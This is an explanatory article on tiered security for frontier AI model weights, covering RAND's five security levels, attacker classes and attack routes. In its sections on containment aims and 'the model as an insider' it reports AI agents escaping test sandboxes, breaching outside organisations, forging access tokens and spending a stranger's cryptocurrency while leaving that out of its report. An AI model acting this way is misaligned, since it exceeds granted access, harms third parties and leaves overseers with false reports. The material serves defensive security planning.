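# Graded physical containment for frontier AI training and model weights

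## What is being contained, and why in grades?

Graded physical containment is an approach to AI security in which the protection around a model, and around the buildings where its developer trains, runs and tests it, rises with what the model can do and with who might want it. The approach applies mainly to frontier models, the most capable of their time. It includes walls, guards, isolated networks, limits on outgoing data, special chips, staff vetting and sealed test environments. Much of its vocabulary comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the US research organisation RAND (2024). The report set out five security levels, from defence against amateurs to defence against the strongest states.

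### The weights

A large language model consists mostly of numbers called weights. During training, software runs enormous amounts of text through the model and adjusts these billions or trillions of numbers until the model's predictions improve. Running the model means passing new text through a long chain of multiplications that use the weights. The money spent on computing time, data, and better methods all goes into producing the weights, so anyone who copies them gets the model without paying to develop it.

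RAND used estimates in 2024 that GPT-4 cost OpenAI $78 million to train and Gemini Ultra cost Google nearly $200 million. Running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words). At those prices, a thief could have generated more than 15 trillion tokens before spending what OpenAI spent on training GPT-4. The prices are now out of date, but weights are worth stealing because training a model costs so much more than running it. To run the model, a thief would still need chips and the model's architecture, which determines how the weights fit together. RAND considers the architecture harder to protect than the weights, and thinks a thief might be able to work it out from them.

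A developer also cannot monitor how a thief uses a stolen copy or cut off the thief's access to it. Thiergart (2025) pointed out in *Security*, a conference talk on data centres and model weights, that whoever holds the weights can remove the developer's safety training. RAND counts at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked and could not be recovered, citing a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

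However, weights are large, which helps the defender. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills two terabytes, about as much as the text of two million long novels. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think-tank report that draws on 21 security experts, calls weights "uniquely defensible assets" for this reason. Nobody can memorise them or pass them on in conversation, and moving them secretly over a network is harder than moving a document. Ideas are easier to take, since an engineer can remember an architecture, and Thiergart says some of the most valuable training techniques come to a couple of lines of code. A developer can lose a good deal without its weights being stolen, either through such algorithmic insights or through distillation (training another model on the outputs of a stronger one).

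The size of the weights gives only partial protection, though, because a two-terabyte drive fits in a shirt pocket. Size works as a defence where the operator has already closed the ports, banned portable drives and limited what the network can carry.

### One model, many copies

The number of copies that could be stolen depends on what the developer is doing with the model. RAND lists five environments that need protection: training, research on the trained model, the developer's own internal use, service to the public, and installations that another organisation runs on its own site. A thief can read any copy whose weights are unencrypted, or an encrypted copy if they can also get the key.

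During training, the current weights are held in the memory of a large cluster of AI chips and change with every step. The software periodically saves a snapshot, called a checkpoint, to disk so that a hardware fault does not wipe out weeks of work. Well before the model is finished, one readable set of weights is therefore spread across the chips, and a growing number of older sets are in storage.

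Stored weights should be easy to protect, because a file that nobody is using can stay encrypted, and a thief who takes it without the key gets two terabytes of unreadable data. But in May 2025 Thiergart said that weights sometimes still sat on researchers' own hardware, including laptops. RAND warns that a single less secure copy can undo otherwise comprehensive security.

Once training ends, most people inside the company who use the model only type requests and read answers, so their computers never need access to the weights. A smaller group needs direct access, either to train the model further on a narrower task (fine-tuning) or to study how it works internally (mechanistic interpretability). *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the highest of RAND's security levels, lists both as work that requires direct access to weights, along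 with training itself and inference, which is running the model to get answers. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about how many people should have this access. Some insisted on the low tens, while others thought so deep a cut was unnecessary or unworkable.

Containment is most confusing during testing, when the word covers both confining the model's actions and securing its weights. Evaluators give the model tools and watch what it tries, usually in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to confine what it does. The weights can sit outside the sandbox, on the machines that compute the model's answers, while only the model's commands run inside. A model can therefore break out of the sandbox while its weights stay on those machines, and a thief can take the weights without entering the sandbox.

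Serving the model to customers then creates many more copies of the weights. Customers receive only text, but every group of machines that answers customers' requests holds a full set of weights in chip memory, and a popular model needs many of these groups. Installing the model at another organisation's site puts a copy in a building that the developer does not control.

Encryption can reduce, but not eliminate, the area where weights are exposed at each of these working stages. In the chip design that Thiergart and colleagues call for, weights arrive encrypted and only the AI chip decrypts them. The weights are still unencrypted in the chip's processing cores and memory while it works, so the draft also calls for protecting those parts against physical tampering.

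### Three aims under one word

People use "containment" to mean preventing theft, confining a model's own actions, and preventing sabotage of the facility. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) already combined the first two. It defined "containment risks" as the risks of merely possessing a powerful model, and its two examples were a stolen model that helps someone produce weapons of mass destruction and a model that escapes by itself during internal use.

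Thieves want a copy of the model weights, and they generally try to take it unnoticed. Some break in over the network, perhaps through a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to the people who could fix it. Theft can also involve an insider, meaning anyone with legitimate access who misuses it, whether by choice, under pressure or because someone has deceived them.

The worry about a model's own actions used to be mostly hypothetical. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped a sandbox and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then warned that its own models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to outside organisations (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). Thiergart and colleagues class a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developer did not intend, as a distinct form of insider. An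 AI agent that writes a company's code has much the same access as the employee who would otherwise write it, but the company cannot vet it by contacting former employers. Thiergart doubts that any containment could hold a superintelligent system indefinitely, and argues for containment as a way to gain time.

A saboteur can do damage without stealing anything, by poisoning training data, making a model subtly worse or disabling a cooling system. Thiergart expects the motive for sabotage to grow as AI takes over more of AI research, because two closely matched rivals could then gain more from slowing each other down than from stealing. She adds that covert damage with gradual effects would be very hard to detect. Thiergart and colleagues address these threats using the three standard objectives of information security: confidentiality (outsiders cannot read the assets), integrity (they cannot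 alter them) and availability (the assets keep working).

Several controls serve more than one of the aims. The broadest is the air gap, which means a system has no network connection to the outside world.

| Control | Thieves | The model's own actions | Sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air gap | Shuts out remote theft | Removes the model's route to the internet | Shuts out remote attacks, but not tampered parts or bad data that staff carry in |
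| Outbound limit (a hardware cap on how much data can leave) | Slows the copying of weights | Slows a model that tries to copy itself out | No help |
| Only tested and signed code near the weights | Blocks a thief's tools | Blocks code that the model wrote and nobody checked | Blocks malicious changes |
| Two people for each sensitive operation | Stops a lone insider | Helps where the model needs staff to act for it | Stops a lone insider |
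| Shielding against stray radio signals | Prevents eavesdropping on the hardware | Little help | Little help |
| Sandbox | Little help | Confines the model's commands | Limits the damage a model can do |
| Screening of incoming data | Some help, since hostile text can turn a model against its owner | Some help, for the same reason | Catches some poisoned data |

Thiergart and colleagues judge that the defences against a misaligned model overlap substantially with those against hostile states. The first three rows of the table support this. However, it is a judgement about design, and their draft contains no measures specific to misaligned models.

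The aims can also conflict. Spare copies of the weights protect against sabotage but give a thief more targets. For its top level, RAND recommends encryption keys with no recovery route, and would not let engineers plug outside equipment into the isolated network even to fix an urgent fault. Both rules help prevent theft but make it harder to keep a service running. Thiergart and colleagues draw their construction rules from the US standard for rooms that hold intelligence secrets, and which parts apply depends on whether the developer is worried mainly about stolen weights and keys or also about sabotage, stolen algorithms and models that act on their own.

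### Why not give every model the strictest protection?

Containment is graded because applying the strictest controls everywhere would make the work slow and unpleasant. Thiergart and colleagues reserve an isolated part of the network, the weight enclave, for machines that can read the weights. Nobody may write code interactively there, and every program must be tested and cryptographically signed before it runs, so a researcher could not change one line and immediately run it again. In the same draft, they concede that training one model across several distant sites may prove infeasible under their rules. RAND expects its fourth level to reduce productivity and convenience significantly more than the three below it, and some of the work for the fifth to take years. US intelligence work is strictly compartmentalised, so people learn only what their own task requires. In Thiergart's view,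 doing the same at AI companies would cause a prohibitive loss of productivity.

At the other extreme, securing any particular copy of a model's weights has no value once the developer has published them, as RAND notes.

Grades deal with everything in between by directing the most spending to where a theft would do the most harm. Irregular, an AI security company whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report, reads it as recommending the top two levels for models with dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is an example of a graded scheme. It recommends precautions against opportunistic theft for a model that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education make known chemical or biological weapons. For a model that could stand in for the few experts able to develop new weapons of that kind, it recommends security roughly in line with RAND's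 fourth level. The exact strength depends on who the most capable plausible attackers are, and Anthropic would discount any that a credible safety regime already binds.

Matching the grade to the model is awkward because a developer finds out what a model can do largely by testing it, and by then the weights have already spent months in a building. Grunewald and Brass Gershovich observe that security is simpler and cheaper to include at the outset than to add later. Thiergart and colleagues go further and say that secure buildings and suitable hardware cannot be retrofitted on short notice. Their task force therefore wants developers to prepare early enough that they could switch on the highest level within six months of deciding to. This means developers have to plan the building from a forecast of the model's capabilities, even if they choose the security level after testing.

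Who picks the grade also matters. Part of the harm from a breach falls on national security and on the company's competitors, so IAPS expects private firms to spend too little on protection. A developer that grades its own models therefore has a reason to grade them low.

### The biosafety analogy

Anthropic's 2023 policy introduced AI Safety Levels "modeled loosely" on the US biosafety levels, which set out the precautions that laboratories must take with dangerous organisms. The first AI level covered systems that obviously pose no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program, and the second covered the leading models of 2023. The third was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or that showed early signs of autonomy. It required security that criminals and other non-state attackers would be unlikely to beat and states could beat only at significant expense.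 Anthropic promised to pause training if a model's abilities called for more protection than the company had in place.

Parts of the analogy hold up well. In both schemes, a level is strictly a set of precautions and only loosely a label for what is inside. Both are meant to let people do useful work with something hazardous rather than forbid it.

Anthropic itself pointed out that the biosafety analogy fails in one respect. The highest biosafety levels deal with pathogens that exist, whereas the higher AI levels described systems nobody had built, and the company left everything above the third level undefined. A model might also drop from the third level to the second if the world's defences against the relevant threat improved.

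The larger problem is that biosafety rules mostly guard against accidents, such as a torn glove or a failed filter, while protection for frontier weights has to plan for a foreign intelligence service that spends years trying to steal them. A virus also doesn't try to escape on purpose, as an AI model might. An escaped pathogen is hard to call back, but doctors can at least trace, isolate and vaccinate. Nothing comparable works on a file in another state's data centre, and the developer may not even know about the theft, because the original is still in place.

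The levels have since lost much of their role at Anthropic, which introduced them. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, write that the older policy paired each level of capability with the safeguards needed to keep risk acceptable. The July 2026 version instead asks developers to make a strong argument that their systems are safe, though the security it recommends still rises with capability. Anthropic says that it cannot commit on its own to its industry-wide recommendations. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US proposal, would have federal agencies publish AI hazard levels within six months, with required safeguards for each, modeled on the biosafety levels and the Department of Energy's hazard categories for nuclear facilities.

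## Who might take the weights, and by what routes?

Saying that weights are secure means little without specifying the attacker. A locked server room will stop a hobbyist with a downloaded hacking tool, but not an intelligence service with an agent on the staff. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* sorts attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and defines each of its five security levels by the class of attacker it should withstand.

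### Five classes of attacker

| Class | People | Time | Budget | What they start with | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited professional expertise in information security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Their own hacking infrastructure | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major infrastructure or, for the insider, access | Crime syndicates, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
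| OC4 | 100, including spies and specialists in physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, the power to intercept communications | Many foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | The few operations that the strongest states care about most |

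The classes describe operations, so the same group can fall into different ones. A capable gang is running an OC2 operation when it scans the internet for easy victims and an OC3 operation when it spends months on one company. RAND estimates that a leading cyber power can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful of OC5 operations. A developer therefore needs to know whether a state is interested in it and how highly that state ranks it as a target.

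The budget column understates what states can do. A security team might estimate that an attacker would need $500,000 to buy or develop a way into the Chrome browser, but a state that already has one from an earlier operation would spend far less to use it again.

Insiders don't fit the scale neatly, since they have much less money and skill than a crime syndicate but already have access. RAND puts them in OC3 because stopping them takes about as much investment as stopping a syndicate, though the measures only partly overlap.

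### Thirty-eight routes

RAND lists 38 attack vectors, or routes to the weights, in nine categories, and it found real cases of the vast majority. Most of these cases did not involve AI, because the same methods work against banks and governments.

- Running unauthorised code (4 routes): the attacker uses a software flaw to run a program on someone else's machine. NSO Group, a spyware company, had an iMessage exploit that for years let its clients run malware on any iPhone without the owner knowing.
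- Compromising existing credentials (4 routes): the attacker steals a password or key, or tricks someone into handing it over. Whoever breached Uber in 2022 got in by deceiving an employee, and got past the second login step the same way.
- Undermining the access control system (4 routes): the attacker breaks the lock itself. The CIA and German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and weakened the encryption in its products.
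- Bypassing the security system altogether (3 routes): the attacker finds a copy or an entrance that nobody thought to protect. In 2017 a Heathrow Airport employee dropped an unencrypted USB stick in the street with the airport's patrol and camera details on it.
- AI-specific attacks (5 routes): the attacker exploits the software that trains and runs models, or learns about the weights from the model's answers. Researchers recovered one layer of several OpenAI models through ordinary customer access.
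- Nontrivial access to data or networks (3 routes): the attacker crosses an air gap, taps a line or reads a machine's stray emissions. One research team extracted decryption keys from outside the room with $3,000 of equipment.
- Unauthorised physical access (7 routes): the attacker gets to the machines, by stealth or by force. Thieves posing as overnight janitors installed keystroke loggers at a Sumitomo Mitsui Bank office in London.
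- Supply chain attacks (3 routes): the attacker goes through a supplier. Hackers reached the financial details of 110 million customers of Target, a US retailer, by way of its heating and air conditioning contractor.
- Human intelligence (5 routes): the attacker bribes, threatens or plants people, as when two US Navy sailors allegedly sold military information to China.

A real theft would usually combine several of these routes. An attacker might trick an engineer out of a password, use that account to gain wider permissions, and find the encrypted weights, but would then need the key to read them. Stray emissions leak data far too slowly to carry terabytes of weights, but they could leak the key, which is tiny and would let the attacker decrypt a file copied by another route.

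Air gaps also isolate networks less completely than the name suggests. RAND cites a count of 17 malware frameworks that used USB devices to cross air gaps over 15 years, all suspected to be the work of states. Many secret government networks automatically test for contact with the internet, and one expert told RAND that these tests picked up unintended communication about 300 times a year.

The list covers only the theft or imitation of weights. RAND left out poisoned training data, for instance, because it is less likely to help a thief.

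### What only states can do

RAND then scored every route for every class. A score of 1 means up to a 20 percent chance that a single operation succeeds, and each further point adds 20 percentage points, so 5 means more than 80 percent. Here are 15 of the 38 rows.

| Route | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering (deceiving staff) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Extra, less secure copies of the data | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
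| Finding and exploiting individual zero-days | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Direct access to zero-days at scale | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Digital access to air-gapped networks | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Placing a candidate in a job | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Financial or legal leverage over the organisation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Defeating electronic locks, cameras and alarms | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
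| Armed break-in | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Side channels, including stray emissions | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Breaking into tamper-resistant hardware | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Extracting weights through queries | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Backdoors planted in security products | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The last nine rows are the routes that open only to states: all of them score 1 for the first three classes and higher for OC4 or OC5. (RAND's own text says eight and its overview says about a dozen, but the full table has nine.)

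Few of those nine rows involve hacking in the everyday sense. The most promising routes for a state are placing a candidate in a job at the company, gaining leverage over the company, and defeating its locks and cameras. Placing a candidate works because many organisations fill the same kind of job in the same way, so a state can train agents years in advance and choose the target later. Prompt software updates and strong passwords protect well against criminals, but they don't stop an agent who has passed the interviews and been hired.

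In other cases, states have the same tools as criminals but more of them. Criminals also find or buy zero-days, but a state may hold dozens at once. RAND points out that monitoring software and a few layers of defence can stop an attacker with two zero-days but fail against one with 50, who has more than enough for every layer.

The scores also assume that the attacker is a foreign state trying to stay hidden. Protecting the weights is much harder for a company if the intelligence services of the country it operates in use state power against it.

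### How good are the estimates?

The scores are expert judgement. RAND interviewed 32 people: 14 from frontier AI companies, six from government national-security posts, six from the security industry, four independent AI experts who used to work at frontier developers, and two specialists in insider threats. They gave initial scores, commented on drafts and debated them in workshops. Most commented on fewer than half of the routes. RAND calls the result a "center of mass" of opinion rather than an average, and it discarded claims that known cases contradicted.

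The scores in the table assume that the victim is an average technology company with only basic security, except where the route involves beating a particular defence. An attack counts as a success if it brings the thief closer to the weights, even if the thief never gets the two terabytes out of the building. A 5 for social engineering therefore means that someone will probably fall for the trick.

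A score of 1 can also understate the risk. If an attack has a 10 percent chance of working and the attacker makes ten independent attempts, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one works. Real attempts on one company are not independent, since a failure may alert the defenders, but RAND is still generous to the defender when it treats attacks scored 1 as infeasible in assigning security measures.

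The experts mostly agreed about ordinary hacking and about the three weaker classes of attacker. They disagreed about states, and about attacks through emissions, buildings, suppliers and spies, so the scores are least certain in the rows and columns that should decide how the most dangerous models are protected. RAND thinks any errors probably underestimate the threat, because the public record leaves out most of what states do. The order of the rows is more reliable than the numbers in them, because the scores would have to be very wrong for military takeover to be easier than phishing.

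### What AI does to the classes

RAND published these scores in 2024 and marked seven routes, including social engineering and password cracking, as liable to change very rapidly. The attackers have changed since then, but *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a 2026 RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, reprints the five class definitions word for word.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes people who used its Claude models for attacks between December 2025 and August 2026. It concludes that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state operations and individuals. Some of the best evidence comes from attacks by suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and threatens to publish it. In one attack, they used a single stolen developer token (a digital key) to gain full control of the victim's cloud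 systems in about three hours. In another, they gathered more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. They also took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider. A terabyte is half the size of a model with a trillion weights, so the size of the weights would not have protected a company that monitored its outgoing traffic no better than this provider did.

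Of the attacker resources RAND lists, AI supplies labor and expertise, and it may also reduce the budget an attacker needs. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) reports on an AI agent that takes over other people's exposed models and uses them to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency, while the victims pay for the computing.

AI helps state attackers too. Anthropic tracked a group that targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and that it links to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group associated with Russian intelligence. Whenever a security product detected the attackers' malware, AI agents rewrote and rebuilt the malware until the product no longer detected it. Detection used to create weeks of work for an attacker, but it may now create more work for the defender than for the attacker.

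Anthropic's evidence covers only attackers who used its own models, and nobody knows how well they would have done without them. The reported victims are mostly ordinary companies and government bodies, which should be easier targets than a frontier developer. However, except in one case of distillation, the attackers had only Anthropic's less capable models, so these cases provide little evidence of how much the strongest models would help an attacker.

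AI doesn't give a criminal gang legal cover, a wiretap on the phone network or an agent who has spent ten years undercover, so most of the nine state-only routes should remain state-only for now. The exceptions might be side channels and extraction through queries, where the main obstacle is expertise. A developer that plans for OC3 should expect OC3 attackers to have some OC4 skills on the digital routes.

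### The model as an insider

*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, a 2024 paper on how a developer could argue that a model is not secretly working against it, lists "human and AI insiders" among the adversaries that security must match. An AI agent at a developer is literally an insider, because it already has an employee's access. Controls on human insiders mostly restrict what an account can do: a second person approves sensitive operations, nobody gets more access than the job needs, and logs record everything. These controls apply whether a person or a program is using the account, and regardless of why it misbehaves.

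This is a practical advantage, because a developer can start on the defences without settling whether models have goals of their own. The Hugging Face breach was not the only case of this behaviour. *OpenAI Models Hacked Data Portals, Raided a Crypto Wallet to Finish Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) describes models that were asked to look up public data but forged access tokens and took non-public records. Another model, much like an embezzling employee, spent test cryptocurrency from a stranger's wallet and left that out of its report.

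The comparison is imperfect. RAND's typical insider has much less expertise than a professional hacking team, while a frontier model may have both insider access and expert hacking skill, and can run as thousands of copies. That looks more like OC4 than OC3. The threat of prison also doesn't deter a model. But the developer can record everything the model does, replay a situation repeatedly and switch the model off, which no employer can do with staff.

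Outsiders can also exploit a model that has internal access. Hostile text in its input may cause it to run an attacker's code, and RAND scores this route at 3 even for OC2. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that an internal coding assistant with broad access may show restricted information to staff who lack clearance for it, and that an attacker could poison training data so that the trained model leaks secrets when triggered.

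### Has anyone stolen weights yet?

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, reports that there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. It evidently doesn't count the Meta and Mistral leaks as thefts. The finding appears to hold a year later. The publicly reported incidents of 2026 include stolen access keys, hijacked models and distillation, but none is a confirmed theft of a leading developer's closed weights. *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (eSecurity Planet, 2026) reports that US agencies accused six China-based companies of using distillation to copy the abilities of American models on a large scale.

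How reassuring this is depends on whether a theft would have become public, which is more likely if the thief was a criminal gang than a state. Gangs make money by announcing what they have stolen, as ShinyHunters does, or by selling it, and buyers talk. A state that stole weights would have no reason to announce it. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the attacks they know of by well-resourced states never become public. RAND also cites a median of five years between one party finding a zero-day and an outsider detecting it.

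Suppose, for illustration, that before looking at the record someone puts the chance of a past theft by criminals at 20 percent, and the chance of one by a state also at 20 percent. If a theft by criminals would have become public 80 percent of the time, the absence of any report lowers the chance that one happened to about 5 percent. If a theft by a state would have become public only 10 percent of the time, the chance falls only to about 18 percent. The absence of reported thefts is therefore decent evidence about OC3 but almost none about OC5.

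Another possible explanation is that theft may not have been worth the trouble. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best closed models are less than a year ahead of the best models with openly published weights, and distillation can narrow a gap without a break-in. If so, the record is better evidence of past motives than of present defences, and it could change as soon as one developer has a model that nobody else can match. Bengio and colleagues also cite research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the most capable attackers, and note that developers lack the classified threat intelligence that governments have.

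### Attacks on the buildings

Physical attacks on data centres are on the public record. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three data centres belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud computing company. Drones "directly struck" two sites in the United Arab Emirates, in Amazon's words, and another that landed nearby damaged a third site in Bahrain (Fortune, 2026). The strikes caused structural damage and disrupted power. Kahn (2026), also in Fortune, reports that they forced the facilities offline and interrupted banking and payments. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* adds that Iran confirmed it had targeted Amazon's infrastructure, and that the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, called this the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of that size.

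Amazon divides a region into separate zones so that a fire or power cut in one leaves the others running. The drones disabled two of the three zones in the Emirates region on the same day. Spreading machines over several sites protects well against accidents, which rarely hit two sites at once, but much less well against an attacker who knows where the sites are.

The AWS facilities that Iran struck in Bahrain and the UAE were commercial cloud sites, and nothing public suggests that Iran was after model weights or destroyed any. AI may still have been part of the reason for the strikes. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that the US military runs an unclassified version of Claude on AWS, though the military didn't say whether the strikes affected its work. Iran also threatened other data centres in the region.

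RAND's scale rates security against theft and barely covers drone attacks, so a developer could meet its highest level and still lose a training run to one. The closest entry is military takeover, where soldiers seize the building and the machines in it, as they did at data centres across Myanmar during the 2021 coup. RAND scores that at 2 even for the strongest states, partly because it would provoke serious retaliation. Wrecking a data centre from the air is much easier than seizing it intact, and Iran was willing to do it in the middle of a war.

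Covert sabotage falls between theft and open attack. The best-known precedent is Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. It used at least four zero-days and reached an isolated facility, allegedly on a USB device that a mechanic carried in. RAND cites reporting that the operation set up several front companies to get him inside. An attacker who can get this kind of access to steal weights can also use it for sabotage, which wouldn't require getting terabytes of data out.

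## What does each of the five security levels require?

RAND's benchmark for each of its five security levels lists the minimum measures that a system probably needs to withstand that level's class of attacker. The levels are cumulative, so a developer at SL3 also implements all the measures for SL1 and SL2.

RAND assigned each measure to a security level by finding the weakest class of attacker with more than a 20 percent chance of succeeding at the attack the measure guards against. For side-channel attacks, the three weaker classes don't pass that threshold but ordinary state operations do, so protection against stray emissions starts at SL4. RAND then revised the lists with its experts over several rounds, partly because measures affect one another and a system needs backups for controls that fail.

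| | SL1 | SL2 | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Amateurs (OC1) | Individual professionals (OC2) | Crime syndicates, insiders (OC3) | Ordinary state operations (OC4) | Top-priority state operations (OC5) |
| Storage of weights | Encryption where practical | Servers only, with managed keys | A few central locations, on dedicated machines | Physically separate systems with capped output | Isolated network or tamperproof devices |
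| Physical access | Ordinary cloud data centre | Guards, visitor log | Two locked doors or checkpoints, regular sweeps | Guards on every route, no phones or laptops | Armed guards, nobody alone with the system |
| Permitted software | Reputable products | Secure development rules | Full inventory, two approvals for sensitive code | Only reviewed programs on an approved list | In-house, or from extremely reliable sources |
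| Network | Firewall, two-step login | Separate guest network, hardware login keys | Security checks on every device that connects | Special-purpose hardware at every connection | Outside connections only where production needs them |
| Staff | Training on joining | Regular training, phishing drills | Background checks, insider programme | Vetting like that of nuclear weapons staff | Physical protection, counterintelligence support |
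| Hardware supply | Recent devices | Vendor reviews | Makers with a clean record | Audits of the code in every device | In-house, or makers that security agencies trust |
| Testing by hired attackers | None, only internal reviews | Accredited outside testers | Elite team with source code and staff logins | Team with experience of foreign intelligence services | As SL4, plus an in-house team hunting zero-days |
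| Independent layers of defence | No requirement | No requirement | 2 | 4 | 8 |

### SL1 and SL2: ordinary good practice

A small company can reach SL1 by buying modern products and choosing strict settings. Its weights are mostly stored with a cloud provider, whose guards protect all the customers' servers, and its security team can be one person. RAND advises companies at this stage against writing their own security tools, because doing so is more likely to introduce new flaws than to fix old ones. RAND thinks SL1 reliably stops only the most trivial attackers.

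SL2 mostly requires the company to apply basic security measures everywhere. It must keep weights only on servers, encrypt them with strong keys held in a dedicated management system, and either block unauthorised copies or regularly search its network for them. Staff devices must install security updates within about seven days, down from two weeks at SL1. For sensitive work, employees log in with a physical security key, because an attacker can trick someone into reading out a code from a text message. The security team sends staff fake phishing emails to see who falls for them.

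These controls are ordinary. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a general guide, recommends several of them to anyone who deploys a model, including encryption and the use of servers instead of local devices. Even so, according to Thiergart, researchers sometimes still kept weights on their laptops in 2025, which would have failed SL2.

The SL2 benchmark isn't designed to stop a dishonest employee, and RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a system at this level.

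### SL3: the attacker may already be inside

At SL3, the company has to assume that attackers have access or knowledge it didn't expect. They may work there, have a zero-day, or have studied the system for longer than the people who built it. RAND's main response is to reduce what they can attack. The company keeps the weights in a few places, on machines that run only equally secure workloads and that it shares with no other organisation, which rules out much of the ordinary cloud. Every path from a public space to the servers passes two locked doors or staffed checkpoints. Guards search the premises for intruders about every hour, and staff search for hidden devices about every month.

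Printers and thermostats must meet the same kind of security policy as laptops before they join the network. Suppliers that could reach sensitive material need security as good as the developer's own. This rule might have prevented the break-in at Target, where the attackers got in through its air conditioning contractor.

SL3 also introduces independent layers of defence. A layer counts only if the security team believes it would hold even if an attacker had beaten all the others. Testers attack each layer separately, and if one fails, the company has to treat the whole system as having failed. The testers are an elite outside team with a large budget, the system's source code and an employee's login, to find out what an insider could do.

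RAND calls for a security team of at least two dozen people or 5 percent of the company, whichever is larger. At a company of 4,000, that means 200 people, more than the "about 100" RAND suggests for SL4. The SL4 figure is higher only at companies with fewer than 2,000 staff.

### SL4: hardware takes over from software

At SL4, RAND's requirements no longer rely on software or general-purpose hardware at the most important points, because a state may have enough zero-days to get through any software defence. The weights move into a protected setup, which can be a single machine or a whole data centre. Every connection to the outside passes through special-purpose hardware that cannot run arbitrary programs and accepts only a few simple requests. Technicians remove cameras, speakers and wireless parts, and remove USB ports or fill them with glue. Even two people together cannot get to the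 machines without further approval. RAND suspected in 2024 that no standard cloud service could meet these conditions.

The software rules are also much stricter. RAND expects popular machine-learning platforms to fail the security review because they depend on so much other code. A developer would have to put great effort into securing them or build its own. Any change to the code that handles the weights must wait at least 24 hours. Otherwise, an intruder who had taken over several employees' computers could propose a malicious change and approve it overnight.

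RAND recommends that companies vet people with direct access to the weights much as the US vets its nuclear weapons personnel. It also recommends vetting investors, since a state can gain leverage by investing, and giving the security team a veto over product decisions that would weaken protection.

In one test, the company plants a program inside the protected setup that keeps trying to copy itself and contact the internet. If it ever gets through, the isolation has failed.

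The hardware audits were harder to achieve. In 2024, RAND described a particularly large gap in auditing network cards and GPUs (the chips that run most AI models).

### SL5: isolation

RAND defines a system at each of the four lower levels as one that "can likely thwart" the attackers specified for that level. For SL5, it requires only that someone could plausibly claim the system would thwart most of the specified attackers.

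For training, and for research that needs direct access, the weights stay on a network with no general outside connection. No more than 50 gigabytes a month may leave the network by any means, including drives and paper. For serving customers, RAND proposed a device modelled on the hardware security modules that protect the most valuable encryption keys, though it had never seen anyone build such a device. The weights would stay inside a tamperproof box that would answer requests but have no function for releasing the weights. The most critical hardware would also need formal verification, a mathematical proof that the design does what it should.

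Staff inspect every device on the isolated network, perhaps weekly, for drill holes and swapped cables. Senior officials and people who handle sensitive material get bodyguards, because a state could threaten them.

The number of independent layers rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. RAND doesn't derive these numbers, but a calculation shows why more layers help. If an attacker has a 30 percent chance of beating any one layer, the chance of beating all of them is 9 percent with two layers, under 1 percent with four, and less than one in 10,000 with eight. This holds only if the layers are independent, which they aren't if, for example, one administrator manages five of the eight and can defeat all five at once.

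### Who may read the weights

The rules for opening the weights show how the levels differ. At SL1, employees in the right group can open the weights, and the system logs who did so and when. SL2 still gives access to the whole relevant development team, but each person has to use a hardware key, either every time or after a pause of about a minute. At both levels, an authorised person could probably still steal the weights.

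SL3 ends direct reading on any connected machine. Authorised staff have to work with the weights in one of three ways:

- Through functions that the security team has reviewed. Customers send text and get text back, while researchers who fine-tune the model can send data forward through it and corrections back without seeing the weights in between.
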